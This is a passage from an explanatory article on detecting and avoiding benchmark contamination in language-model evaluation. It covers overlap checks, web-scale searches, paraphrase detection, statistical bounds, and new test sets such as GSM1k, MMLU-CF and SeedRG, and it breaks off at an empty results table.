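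*FocusMem* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied both kinds of check. Its agent operates websites with the help of a memory bank, a collection of recordings of completed tasks. The tasks in the bank were already separate from the evaluation tasks. At every step, the search also excluded any recording that had the same task identifier, annotated instance, or instruction template as the current task. A template is an instruction with its specific values replaced by blanks, so finding a flight from Boston to Denver and finding one from Paris to Rome would count as the same task under the template rule.

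The researchers applied the same three criteria to the training recordings and dropped any that matched the memory bank or the evaluation tasks, leaving 23,438. The check matters in training too, because a system that can retrieve the solution to its current training task may learn to copy from memory, which will not help on test tasks whose solutions are not in memory.

The bank still contained demonstrations on the same websites used in the test. The agent's average success rate rose from 28.5% without memory to 48.3% with it, and some of that gain may come from knowing the sites. Zhang and colleagues therefore used the agent without memory only as a reference. Their main comparison was with a simpler memory system, which scored 33.7%. Both systems had the same bank and retrieved the same recordings, so better material cannot explain the 14.6-point difference.

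### What the choice of unit changes

If training and test data are split by page, both can include pages from the same site, which share a layout, house style and regular authors. Both can also include the same syndicated text, because a news agency report can appear on dozens of newspaper sites under different URLs. *TRACE* separated whole sites, which removes the shared house style. But a "site" can be one newspaper or a blogging platform with millions of unrelated authors, and a benchmark written entirely from Wikipedia cannot be split by site.

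Splitting code by repository usually works better than splitting it by file, because files in one repository call the same functions and follow the same conventions. For questions about people or companies, splitting by entity may work better, because several pages can state the same fact about one person.

A builder can also separate two units at once by adding more identifiers to each item. If q3 and q5 in the example were about the same person, a shared name tag would merge {q3} with {q5, q6}. The algorithm stays the same, but there are fewer and larger components, and the score becomes less precise. If *n* test questions come in components of *m*, and results within a component have correlation *ρ*, they are worth about

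n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent questions. With 500 questions and a correlation of 0.3, that is 227 for components of five but only 75 for components of 20.

Separating by topic is stricter than separating by page, and it changes what the benchmark measures. A page split tests a system on new questions about subjects it may have learned about, while a topic split makes the subjects new too. A lower score on the topic split therefore doesn't prove that the page split leaked, since the system may have legitimately learned something about one subject that doesn't carry over to others.

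The effect can be large. In one SkillEvolver task, Zhang and colleagues had an agent develop a form-filling skill using a medical intake form, then tested the skill on a form for a California small claims court. The agent succeeded in all four attempts without the skill and failed all five with it.

Most of what it had learned transferred, and the output still passed 43 of 47 checks. But the skill contained a rule to leave a field empty if the case description did not mention it. That rule was right for the medical form, but the court form has boxes that the applicant must tick "no" even when the description doesn't mention them. A test on another medical form would probably have missed this problem. Whether the problem should count against the skill depends on whether its users will fill in court forms.

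Aggarwal and colleagues likewise describe what their model learned as transferring only partly between applications. They report a "recovery" of 22–27%, presumably of the gain from training on the same software. Their main split has the same applications in training and test, so its score probably overstates how well the model would do with unfamiliar software, even if no test data leaked into training.

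## What do checks of URLs and identifiers miss?

A source-disjoint split works only if every copy of an item has the same identifier. In *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to judge whether a logical encoding of a word problem, written for an automatic solver, is equivalent to a reference encoding. Their main test has 950 encodings of 197 problems, and none of its problem identifiers occurs in the training data. But when they compared the normalised text of the problems, they found that 298 of the 950 encodings (31.4%) were of problems that also appeared in the training data under different identifiers.

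The identifier check worked correctly, but it compares only labels, and these problems had more than one. It is easy to mistake different identifiers for different problems, even after an audit. Elsewhere in the same paper, Singh and colleagues call the training problems "strictly disjoint" from all the test sets, even though some of the same text appears in both under different identifiers.

The check missed some repeated problems, but excluding them barely changed the result. Singh and colleagues measured AUROC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen correct encoding above a randomly chosen incorrect one (0.5 is guessing). The model's AUROC was 0.961 on all 950 rows and 0.955 on the 652 rows whose problem text was new. The strongest rival method, a majority vote over five samples, scored 0.863 on the full test, so repeated problems cannot explain the model's lead.

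The drop of 0.006 understates the advantage on repeated problems because most of the test was new in both cases. If correct and incorrect encodings are spread evenly over new and repeated problems, both rows are new in 47% of the pairs used to calculate AUROC. The other 53% must then average about 0.966 for the overall AUROC to be 0.961, compared with 0.955 for the pairs in which both rows are new. This difference of 0.011 could still be due to chance. When Singh and colleagues fitted a simple classifier to the model's internal activations on the same 950 rows, its AUROC of 0.960 had an interval from 0.932 to 0.981.

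A 31% overlap would usually distort the score more than it did here. The repeated text was the problem statement, but the model had to judge an encoding of it. In a question-answering test, the answer would probably have been in training too. The model in the earlier example was 60% accurate on unseen questions and 95% on seen ones, so an overlap of this size would raise its score by 11 points. The 652 remaining rows may also include paraphrases of training problems, which comparing normalised text cannot find.

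### Comparing the words

Several checks look for copied text directly, and they differ in how much rewording they tolerate. Suppose a test contains this 25-word question:

> A train leaves Lyon at 9:00 and travels 240 kilometres at a constant speed of 80 kilometres per hour. At what time does it arrive?

The training data might contain the same question in capital letters, or with "steady" in place of "constant". They might also contain a paraphrase, such as "Heading out of Lyon at nine, a train keeps to 80 km/h for its whole 240 km journey. When does it reach its destination?" A question with the original wording but a distance of 300 km and a speed of 60 km/h might also appear, but it is not a duplicate because the train arrives at 14:00 rather than noon.

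| Training item | Normalised exact match | Shares 13 words in a row | Shares 8 words in a row | Longest shared run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital letters | Yes | Yes | Yes | 25 words |
| "Steady" for "constant" | No | No | Yes | 12 words |
| Paraphrase | No | No | No | 2 words |
| Different numbers | No | No | Yes | 9 words |

For a normalised exact match, a script converts both texts to lower case, removes punctuation and extra spaces, and compares the results. This is fast, its matches are almost never wrong, and it was enough to find Singh and colleagues' 298 rows. But it misses a copy if even one word has changed. It also fails on ordinary web text, because a question in the middle of a long page never equals the whole page.

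An n-gram check looks for any run of *n* words that occurs anywhere in both texts. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) used runs of 13 words in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, OpenAI's GPT-3 paper. When a run from a test item occurred in a training document, they deleted it along with 200 characters on either side. They ignored runs that occurred in more than ten documents, most of which were stock phrases or legal boilerplate, and threw out any document that broke into more than ten pieces. A bug left some overlaps in the training data, and retraining the model would have cost too much, so they also reported scores on only the test items without a match.

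Checks still commonly look for runs of 13 words. *WorkBorne* (Zhou, Wang et al., 2026) used this length to compare 15,485 recordings of agents at work with the tasks in two agent benchmarks. A 13-word check misses the edited copy of the train question because the replaced word, "constant", is the thirteenth of 25, which leaves only 12 unchanged words on each side. An eight-word check finds the copy but also flags the question with different numbers. Any length from 10 to 12 words would flag the copy and not the other question, but only because of where the changes happen to fall.

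Newer methods can match passages even when a few words differ. The developers of Llama 2, a 2023 model from Meta, let a matching stretch differ in up to four tokens (words or pieces of words). In 2025, the Allen Institute for AI released a tool called decon with its Olmo 3 models. It builds an index of short n-grams from the benchmarks, then samples n-grams from each training document at regular intervals, which keeps the computation manageable for very large datasets. When a sampled n-gram is in the index, the tool extends the match in both directions until there are too many misses, so a single replaced word does not end the match. It then scores the stretch, giving more weight to rare n-grams and taking into account the question, the answer and any accompanying passage. The paraphrase would still go undetected, because it shares almost no n-grams with the original.

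A simpler measure is the longest common substring, the longest run of text that two items share. Dividing its length by the length of the test item gives 48% for the edited copy of the train question, 36% for the one with different numbers and 8% for the paraphrase. Counting all matches might make a long question look copied just because each of its common phrases occurs on some page, whereas the longest run has to come from one place. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024), which compared such measures, found that the longest match was a better signal than all matches combined. The weakness of using the longest match is that a few evenly spaced edits break one long run into several short ones.

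All of these checks also depend on which text they compare. In *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*, Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026) report comparing their training data with the problem statements of the mathematics benchmarks MATH-500 and GSM8K, and with the complete task instructions of Terminal-Bench, which tests agents at a computer's command line. Such command-line tasks also come with a reference solution and a script that checks the result. A training document containing the solution but not the instruction would pass this comparison, although it gives away more than the instruction does.

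### Searching the web for test questions

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, looked for benchmark items in 46 terabytes of text, mostly from the web. They compressed the text into an index less than half its size in which a search takes seconds. For each test item, they took the 50-character strings starting at successive words and calculated the share that occurred anywhere in a given corpus:

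η = strings found / strings searched

They called an item "clean" if η was below 20%, "dirty" if it was 80% or higher, and "suspicious" in between. The train question contains 16 such strings. If the corpus held only the copy with "steady", the search would find six of them, or 37.5%, and the item would count as suspicious. A copy in capital letters would count as clean, because the search is case-sensitive.

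Xu and colleagues checked up to 1,000 test items from each of 24 benchmarks. These are the percentages of dirty items for some of them:

| Benchmark | The Pile (to 2020) | DCLM-baseline (to 2022) | Web crawl, January 2025 | Next web crawl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 13.2 | 27.7 | 13.5 | 9.0 |
| ARC-Challenge, school science | 1.4 | 32.6 | 11.9 | 4.0 |
| OpenbookQA, elementary science | 10.8 | 15.6 | 14.6 | 30.2 |
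| SQuAD, reading comprehension | 2.8 | 40.1 | 2.7 | 33.0 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 0.0 | 0.2 | 5.5 | 0.8 |
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 3.3 |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

SQuAD has the highest figure, with 40.1% of its passages found in a large web corpus. This figure is also the easiest to misread, because for reading tests Xu and colleagues searched for the passage and not the question. SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia, so the overlap is unsurprising, and a model that has read a passage has not necessarily seen the question about it.

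AIME 2024 and GPQA have rates of zero in the two older corpora because neither test existed yet. Xu and colleagues conclude from the later figures that new benchmarks gradually become contaminated. That is plausible, but the rates also vary widely between crawls. SQuAD's rate rose from 2.7% to 33.0% between one crawl and the next, while AIME 2024 fell from three contaminated problems out of 30 to one. Each crawl contains only the pages the crawler happened to fetch, so a low rate in one doesn't show that a model trained on another is uncontaminated.

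A matching question also helps a model more if the answer is next to it. Xu and colleagues had a language model sort the dirty items by what the matching pages contained. In DCLM-baseline, the pages for 82.6% of these items had the question and correct answer as worded in the benchmark, and those for another 2.1% had the answer in other words. The answer was missing for 10.9%, and 1% were false alarms, such as the benchmark question "Where do you buy vegetables?", which appeared in an unrelated dialogue. In the January 2025 crawl, the answer was missing for 30.2%.

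Items that this search labels "dirty" are usually contaminated. A "clean" label is much weaker evidence that an item is uncontaminated, because a paraphrase would get that label too.

### Comparing the meaning

In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) used a language model to reword test questions until an n-gram check no longer found them, then trained Llama 2 models on the reworded questions. The 13-billion-parameter model scored 85.9% on MMLU, about the same as GPT-4, which was then the strongest model available and probably far larger. Such training may also help on test items that have no duplicate in the training data, through transfer.

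*A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case that happened by accident. The training data for its model, Soofi S, included QA-base, which was made by paraphrasing the training questions of 25 benchmarks in English and German. The team meant to leave out the test questions, but their script chose data by the name of the split. GPQA's publishers had released all its questions as a single evaluation split with the default label "train", so the script paraphrased the whole test and added it to the training data.

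As in Singh and colleagues' audit, the label did not match the content. Droste and colleagues examined the rest of QA-base and found three more benchmarks that had got in the same way, each with its only split labelled "train" or "validation".

The leak was not apparent from the model's scores. Its score on GPQA-Diamond, a subset of GPQA, rose gradually by 11.1 points, from 32.3 to 43.4, during the later part of training. Over the same period, it gained 18.3 points on the programming test HumanEval and 9.0 on the science and mathematics part of MMLU. The curve is not enough to determine how much of the GPQA gain came from the leaked questions. There was no sudden jump, possibly because QA-base made up only about 0.05% of the data for that stage. Outsiders found the questions by reading the dataset after its release.

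Droste and colleagues withdrew the GPQA results and now compare each dataset with a list of permitted splits based on its original publication, which addresses the cause. They also added an n-gram check of all training data against their tests. That should catch plain copies, and perhaps paraphrases with long unchanged stretches, but it would not have caught the German versions of English questions or, in the earlier case, the MATH-500 problems in Chinese.

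Finding such duplicates requires some measure of meaning. An embedding model converts a text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors pointing in similar directions. The usual measure of similarity between vectors *a* and *b* is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The builder chooses an embedding model and a threshold, then examines or deletes every pair above the threshold. With a multilingual model, this method can also find matches across languages.

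But texts about the same topic can be similar without being duplicates. An embedding model might well place the training question closer to the version with different numbers, which has nearly all the same words, than to the paraphrase. Any similarity threshold low enough to catch the paraphrase would then catch the harmless version too. Yang and colleagues encountered this problem and concluded that embedding similarity alone was not precise enough.

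"Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples" describes a two-step check for reworded test items. An embedding search retrieves the training items most similar to each test item, and GPT-4 then decides whether any of them is a rewording of it. The check found that between 8% and 18% of HumanEval overlapped with two widely used sets of training data. Anyone using this method must choose how many candidates to retrieve per item, which model judges them, and how the judge's instructions define "the same question". That definition determines whether a question with new numbers counts as a duplicate.

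A judge that reads both texts is the strongest of these checks, but it can't find a duplicate that the search did not retrieve. It may also overlook small differences that change the answer. Singh and colleagues found some evidence of this in a related task. They gave a language model a problem, the reference encoding and another encoding, and compared its verdict with the solver's. The two agreed on 97.4% of the equivalent encodings but on only 55.2% of the others. Some of this disagreement was reasonable, because a few references had left out a condition in the problem. Still, a judge with this tendency would wrongly flag many questions as duplicates when they differ only in a number or a comparison sign. Human judges can recognize duplicates well, as Lewis and colleagues' annotators did with repeated factual questions, but they are too slow to read every pair in a large dataset.

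### What "no overlap found" means

If a check finds no duplicates, there may be none, or the check may be broken. For instance, a script can strip punctuation from one dataset but not the other. The simplest protection is a positive control, in which the builder runs the check on data known to contain duplicates.

Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov (2026), in *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation*, trained a model on 339 mathematics problems and tested it on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA. A search for shared 13-grams found no match between the training problems and any of the three tests. The training problems included all 83 from another competition, the AMC, so they ran the same search with the AMC problems as the test, and it found all 83.

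This makes the zero much more credible. But the control contained copies, so it shows only that the search finds copies. To learn whether a check finds paraphrases, the builder has to plant some, ideally along with translations and edited copies, and count how many the check finds.

Gkountouras and colleagues also compared the training and test problems with an embedding model. The most similar pair had a cosine similarity of 0.687, below their threshold of 0.70. They describe no control for this check, so it is unclear how similar a paraphrased AIME problem would be to the original. If paraphrases typically scored 0.65, the threshold would miss most of them.

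A builder who wants an upper limit on the number of duplicates needs a random sample. Suppose a share *p* of test items have a duplicate in the learning set. If the builder picks *n* test items at random and always recognises a duplicate, the probability of finding none is

(1 − p)^n

If a share *p* of the test items are duplicates, the probability of finding none among *n* randomly chosen items is about (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*. If the builder checks 300 randomly chosen items and finds no duplicates, the true share is therefore below about 1%, with 95% confidence. A test of 1,000 items could still contain up to about ten duplicates.

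In practice the search will miss some duplicates. If it finds a share *r* of them, the limit becomes

p < 3 / (n × r)

A positive control estimates *r*. If the search recovers 60% of planted paraphrases, for example, finding nothing for 300 items limits the share to about 1.7% rather than 1%. The 1.7% limit assumes that the planted paraphrases are about as hard to find as the real ones and that the sampled items are independent, which questions from the same article are not.

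The sample must be drawn from test items, not from pairs of test and training items. Suppose a test has 1,000 items and the training set has 20,000, with exactly one duplicate for each test item. The test is completely contaminated, yet only one pair in 20,000 is a duplicate. A check of 300 random pairs would have a 98.5% chance of finding none. The 3/n rule would then correctly limit duplicates to 1% of pairs, but that limit allows 200 duplicates per test item.

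Builders more often rank all the pairs by similarity and read the top few hundred. This is a sensible way to look for duplicates, and a single hit proves overlap. But if there are no hits, the 3/n rule does not apply, because the pairs were not a random sample. The builder has checked only those few hundred pairs and must trust the ranking for the rest. In a test full of questions about trains, the top pairs could all be questions with different numbers, and every real paraphrase could be further down the list.

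The two approaches work well together. The builder picks test items at random, retrieves the most similar training items for each, and has a person or model judge them. Lewis and colleagues used this method to look for repeats of 1,000 test questions from each benchmark. If they had found none, the limit would have been 0.3% divided by *r*. Because they retrieved candidates by answer, *r* would have depended on how often a paraphrase had a similar answer.

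## How can new test questions match old ones without copying them?

Once a test has been online for a few years, many models have probably trained on it, and the builder usually cannot search their training data to find out. But the builder can write a second test of the same kind from other material and see whether models do worse on it. This is schema-matched generation, and it usually has six steps:

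1. Fix the schema: the fields of an item, the question types, the answer format and the share of items at each level of difficulty.
2. Draw sources that no item in the old set uses. Some generators take them from after a model's cut-off date, as AntiLeakBench does, or invent them.
3. Write the items, by hand or with a language model.
4. Verify the answers, ideally by having someone solve each item without seeing the intended answer.
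5. Remove duplicates, both within the new set and between the new set and the old one.
6. Compare the two sets on everything measurable, such as length, number of steps and label proportions, and replace items until they agree.

Here is an invented item with a schema-matched counterpart:

| Field | Old item | New item |
|---|---|---|
| Source | A bakery's sales report | A paint shop's price list |
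| Question | A bakery packs 6 rolls in a bag. It sells 14 bags on Monday and half as many on Tuesday. How many rolls does it sell in the two days? | Nadia has 200 euros. She buys 3 tins of paint at 18 euros each and a brush for 9 euros. How many euros does she have left? |
| Question type | Word problem with three operations | Word problem with three operations |
| Answer format | Positive whole number | Positive whole number |
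| Answer | 126 | 137 |

Turning the bakery into a florist who ties 6 roses in a bunch and sells 14 bunches on Monday would have been easier, but the new item would be a semantic duplicate because the answer would still be 126. Changing the numbers too would prevent a model from recalling the answer, but the model could still reuse a memorised solution (halve, add, multiply). The paint question needs a different sequence of operations.

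The two items may still differ in difficulty. Both take three operations, but a model might make more errors subtracting from 200 than halving 14. Small differences like this can add up over a whole test.

### Memorisation or harder questions?

Suppose a model scores 82% on the old set and 71% on the new one. It may have memorised part of the old set, or the new questions may just be harder. To separate the two, the builder can give both sets to a reference model that has not memorised the old one, and calculate a difference in differences:

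D = (old − new, tested model) − (old − new, reference model)

If the reference model scores 64% on the old set and 57% on the new one, then

D = (82 − 71) − (64 − 57) = 11 − 7 = 4 points

The reference model had not memorised the old questions but still scored 7 points lower on the new ones, so the builder attributes 7 points of the tested model's 11-point drop to harder questions. The other 4 points may come from memorisation, or from anything else that helped the tested model specifically on the old questions.

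This works only if the reference model was never trained on the old set or paraphrases of it. If it was, memorisation will account for part of its own drop in score, and D will be too small. Neither model can have been trained on the new set, and both need the same prompts and scoring.

The extra difficulty must also lower both models' scores by the same number of points, which is harder to arrange. A model that solves 1% of the old set cannot lose 7 points, however hard the new set is. Even a reference model at 64% may be too weak for a tested model at 82%. If harder questions reduce the odds of a correct answer by the same factor for both models, a fall from 64% to 57% corresponds to a fall from 82% to about 77.3%. Memorisation would then account for 6.3 points of the tested model's drop instead of 4. The best reference model is therefore one that scores about the same as the tested model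 on the new set, rather than on the old set, where memorisation may have inflated the tested model's score.

D is also imprecise because it combines four scores. With 1,000 questions in each set, its standard error is up to about 3 points, so a D of 4 could well be due to chance.

### GSM1k

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes GSM1k, a set of 1,205 school mathematics problems built to match GSM8K. People wrote all the problems without help from language models. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems that took a certain number of steps and had to write a new problem that took the same number and was not a paraphrase. The researchers chose how many problems to request at each step count so that the distribution matched their estimate for GSM8K.

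Other annotators then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded the problem if the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,419 passed, and a further audit left 1,375. The answers still tended to be slightly larger numbers than GSM8K's, and language models make more mistakes with large numbers, so the researchers dropped another 170 problems to bring the answer sizes in line with GSM8K's. They paid annotators about $180,000 in all.

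GSM1k's creators checked its match to GSM8K in three ways. In the first, 19 people tried to pick out the one GSM1k problem in sets of five, where the other four came from GSM8K. They succeeded in 21.83% of 1,205 attempts, which is not clearly better than the 20% expected from guessing. In the second, 14 people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes, averaging 4.07 from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k. The new set may therefore be slightly easier, though 14 people are too few to be sure.

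For the third check, the researchers used GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B as reference models because their training data predate GSM8K. Each model scored about the same on GSM8K and GSM1k. But the largest version of GPT-2 solved only 0.9% of GSM8K and 0.7% of GSM1k, so it had almost no room to score lower on the new set.

Braun calls GSM1k a "commissioned twin" and describes a stricter standard for such sets. If no contamination has occurred, someone who sees only an item's text should do no better than chance at telling which set it came from. A classifier trained on the text can test this, and may pick up regularities that human judges miss.

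These are some of Zhang and colleagues' results, as percentages of problems solved. The last column gives the gap under a second prompt, which had worked examples from outside GSM8K and a slightly different answer format.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Gap | Gap with second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7 | 35.7 | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | 82.6 | 75.4 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6 | 50.4 | 6.3 | 3.4 |
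| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 75.2 | 69.0 | 6.2 | 2.3 |
| Llama-2-70B | 55.2 | 54.4 | 0.8 | −1.3 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 92.9 | 0.2 | −1.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3 | 85.4 | −0.1 | −1.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2 | 82.4 | −2.2 | −0.6 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL | 18.7 | 21.7 | −3.1 | 6.4 |

The strongest models of the time scored almost the same on GSM8K and the new questions, while nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did better on GSM8K. For some models, the results depend heavily on the prompt. DeepSeek-Math solved 18.7% of GSM8K with the first prompt and 76.0% with the second, and its gap between the two tests changed from −3.1 to 6.4 points. The first score was probably low because the scoring program could not find the model's answers in that format.

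A difference in differences removes some of this noise. Llama-2-70B did about as well as Phi-2 on both sets, so it is a reasonable reference model in that respect. With the first prompt, D for Phi-2 is 6.3 − 0.8 = 5.5 points, and with the second it is 3.4 + 1.3 = 4.7. D hardly changes, even though Phi-2's own gap nearly halves. Llama-2-70B may have trained on GSM8K too, in which case D is too small. The standard error is about 2.8 points, so the evidence about any one model is modest. Zhang and colleagues sensibly put more weight on patterns across model families.

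A higher score on GSM8K than on GSM1k does not prove that a model trained on GSM8K's test questions. Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8K test, which should be higher if the model had trained on that text. This measure had a weak positive rank correlation (0.36) with the gap between the two scores. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest gaps but assigned the text a relatively low probability. The researchers suggest that it learned GSM8K's reasoning from training on solution steps, without training on the questions themselves. Developers can also produce a gap by collecting training data that resemble a benchmark, or by releasing whichever version of a model scores best on it. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in model evaluation, also concludes that GSM1k does not separate contamination from other explanations.

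A zero gap also doesn't prove that a model never saw GSM8K. By the earlier formula, contamination adds c(m − a) to a score, and this term is zero if the model would have solved the seen problems anyway. Zhang and colleagues think this is why the strongest models had no gap. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the training data for that model alone.

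### MMLU-CF

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *MMLU-CF*, used existing questions to make a new version of MMLU, the multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. They extracted 2.7 million questions from public web pages and narrowed them down to 20,000. Since models might have trained on those pages, the researchers applied three decontamination rules:

1. GPT-4o rephrases the question.
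2. A script shuffles the answer options.
3. For half the questions, chosen at random, the script replaces one option with "None of the other choices". If it replaces the correct option, the new one becomes the correct answer.

The first two rules make it harder for a model to succeed by remembering the wording of a question or the letter of its answer. They do not help if the model remembers the answer itself. This could happen, since models did well on MMLU after Yang and colleagues trained them on reworded versions of its questions. Whether remembering the answer should count against a model depends on whether the test is meant to measure knowledge or reasoning.

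Every model scored lower on the new questions than on MMLU. OpenAI's o1 fell from 92.3% to 80.3%, GPT-4o from 88.0% to 73.4%, and Llama-3.3-70B from 86.3% to 68.8%. But Zhao and colleagues did not try to match MMLU's difficulty. GPT-4o rated the difficulty of questions from 0 to 9, and nearly a third of MMLU's were below level 4. The researchers selected new questions with ratings centred on level 6, and their third rule made those questions even harder.

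They also tested GPT-4o on both sets of questions before and after applying the rules, which helps to explain its 14.6-point drop:

| Version | MMLU | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 88.0 | 79.8 |
| Rephrased and shuffled | 85.0 | 77.9 |
| Rephrased, shuffled and one option sometimes replaced | 79.8 | 73.4 |

GPT-4o scored 8.2 points lower on the new questions than on MMLU before any rule changed them, and applying the rules lowered its score by another 6.4. Rephrasing and shuffling are the best test for memorised wording because they should not make a question harder. They lowered GPT-4o's score by 3.0 points on MMLU and 1.9 on the new questions, a difference of 1.1 points. The difference was 1.6 points for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 0.9 for Llama-3.1-8B.

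Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models had memorised more of MMLU than of the new set. The direction of the difference supports this, but memorised wording seems to explain only a small part of the 14.6 points. Some of the initial 8.2 could come from MMLU answers that GPT-4o remembers in any wording. The rest presumably comes from harder questions, but we can't tell how much without a clean reference model.

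Comparing similar models is more informative. Qwen2-72B and Llama-3-70B scored 82.3% and 82.0% on MMLU, but 63.7% and 68.9% on MMLU-CF. Their scores fell by 18.6 and 13.1 points, so D is 5.5 points for Qwen2-72B. A general increase in difficulty cannot easily explain this difference, but the new mix of subjects may suit Llama-3-70B better, and that model may have trained on MMLU too.

MMLU-CF has a public validation set of 10,000 questions and a closed test set of another 10,000 with similar subjects and difficulty. Before publication, 96% of the score differences between the two sets were below one point. The sets match each other much more closely than MMLU-CF matches MMLU. If a later model scores several points higher on the public set, harder questions in the closed set cannot explain the gap, so no reference model is needed to rule that out.

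### Automated generators

GSM1k cost about $150 per problem. Language models can write questions for a tiny fraction of that, but the builder then has to check their quality.

*YourBench* (Shashidhar, Fourier and colleagues, 2025) turns any collection of documents into a test. It divides each document into passages and gives them to several language models, along with a summary of the whole document. Each model writes questions and answers and quotes the text that supports them. The tool compares the quotations with the passage and keeps only items whose average match is above 0.85. It then groups questions with very similar embeddings and keeps one from each group, weighted by the group's size.

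The quotation check confirms that the quoted text exists, but not that the question is clear or the answer correct. Human annotators therefore rated about 2,000 questions, with three ratings for each, and found about 85% valid. The models with the highest validity rates did not always write the most varied questions. OpenAI's o3-mini, for example, reached 96% validity, but its questions covered a narrow range.

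Shashidhar and colleagues also used a few Wikipedia pages per subject to produce new questions imitating seven MMLU subjects, for under $15 in total. They tested eight models on the old and new questions. Across the 56 combinations of model and subject, old and new scores had a correlation of only 0.38. When each model's scores were averaged across subjects, the old and new questions ranked the models in the same order. Shashidhar and colleagues report seven data points for this comparison, although eight models should give eight averages.

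A perfect ranking is a good sign, but models of very different ability are easy to rank. The new questions were also harder, so a builder could not take a lower score on them as evidence that a model had memorised the old ones. Most models have probably trained on Wikipedia, so new questions about its pages may still test facts the models have already seen.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation*, tried to keep the difficulty the same by preserving each question's structure. Their method, SeedRG, produces tests for systems that look up documents before answering. It extracts a graph of people, places and other things, and how they are related, from an existing question and its documents. A language model then replaces each person, place or thing with another of the same type that models are unlikely to know. For example, a question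 about the nationality of the Hurlingham Reggae Band's lead singer becomes one about a band called Mellow Vibes Harmony.

The method makes the same substitutions in the question, answer and documents, and checks that the graph still has the same structure. It also has a language model answer the new question three times without the documents, and rejects the question if any answer is right.

For comparison, the researchers had a model write new questions directly from an example. These are GPT-5's scores on HotpotQA, one of the three original benchmarks, and on both kinds of new question:

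| Questions | Without documents | With the right documents |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 50.0 | 83.8 |
| Written directly | 19.0 | 69.0 |
| SeedRG | 1.4 | 43.2 |

SeedRG removed most of the questions that GPT-5 could answer from memory. The abstract reports a reduction of at least 78%, but the figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 work out to 71% on HotpotQA and 67% on 2WikiMultihopQA.

The last column casts doubt on whether the difficulty stayed the same. Suppose that GPT-5, when given the documents, still correctly answered every question it could answer without them. The documents then let it answer 68% of the remaining questions (33.8 of the other 50 percentage points). If the new set were equally hard and GPT-5 could not answer any of it from memory, it should score about 68%, but it scored 43.2%. The HotpotQA set has only 74 questions, and questions about familiar subjects may be easier in other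 ways, but the shortfall is large. Changing the names may have made some documents inconsistent or harder to follow. Liu and colleagues found that rewiring the graphs lowered accuracy, so structure affects difficulty, but other things can too.

*Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) presents FLAME, which writes multiple-choice questions from textbooks and focuses on getting the answers right. It first removes the end-of-chapter exercises so that it does not copy them. Gemini 3.1 Pro builds a chain of reasoning steps from the chapter, then writes a question that those steps solve. Claude Opus 4.6 checks each step, which is easier than solving the problem from scratch. The two models repair or discard faulty questions.

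This produced 1,854 questions on machine learning and finance for $515, or about 28 cents each. Experts spent 118 hours checking samples. In the random samples, they found 3 wrong answers among 100 machine learning questions and none among 80 on corporate finance or 22 on personal finance. Islam and colleagues compare this with published error rates of 5% for GSM8K and 6.5% for MMLU. The overall rate of 3 in 202 seems lower, but by the earlier 3/n rule, the error rate for personal finance could be as high as about 14%, because only 22 questions were checked.

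To test for memorisation, the researchers hid one wrong option in each question and asked models to guess its exact text. Models succeeded much less often on FLAME's questions than on older benchmarks. This is good evidence that the models had not memorised FLAME's questions, though they may already have known the facts in them.

### How generation can leak

A language model asked for a new anatomy question in the style of MMLU may reproduce an old one it memorized in training. Giving it an unused source makes this less likely but doesn't prevent it. The model may also copy examples in its prompt. FLAME's prompts included a few problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test of expert knowledge, and the model could have imitated them too closely. The builder should compare the finished questions with the old test to find paraphrases as well as copied text.

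Telling the model to be original is not enough. In their prompt for direct writing, Liu and colleagues asked for entirely different facts and for questions that no one could answer without the documents. Models still answered between 18% and 53% of the questions without the documents. One question was about the nationality of the director of *Pan's Labyrinth*, a famous film.

A second kind of leak occurs when one pipeline produces both the training and test sets. The items may have different sources but the same templates, and a model that learns the templates will do better on the test than on questions from other pipelines. This could have happened with the LoCoMo-style training dialogues, since they came from the benchmark's generator.

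Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReasonSTL*, made a test that helps measure this. They trained a small model to translate engineering requirements into formulas, such as one stating that an aircraft must exceed a certain altitude within half an hour. Their 28,880 examples in English and Chinese came from templates. For each example, a script fixed the formula and a language model then wrote a matching requirement. The researchers also had people write roughly 200 requirements and formulas without the templates.

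| Percentage correct | ReasonSTL | DeepSeek-V4 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
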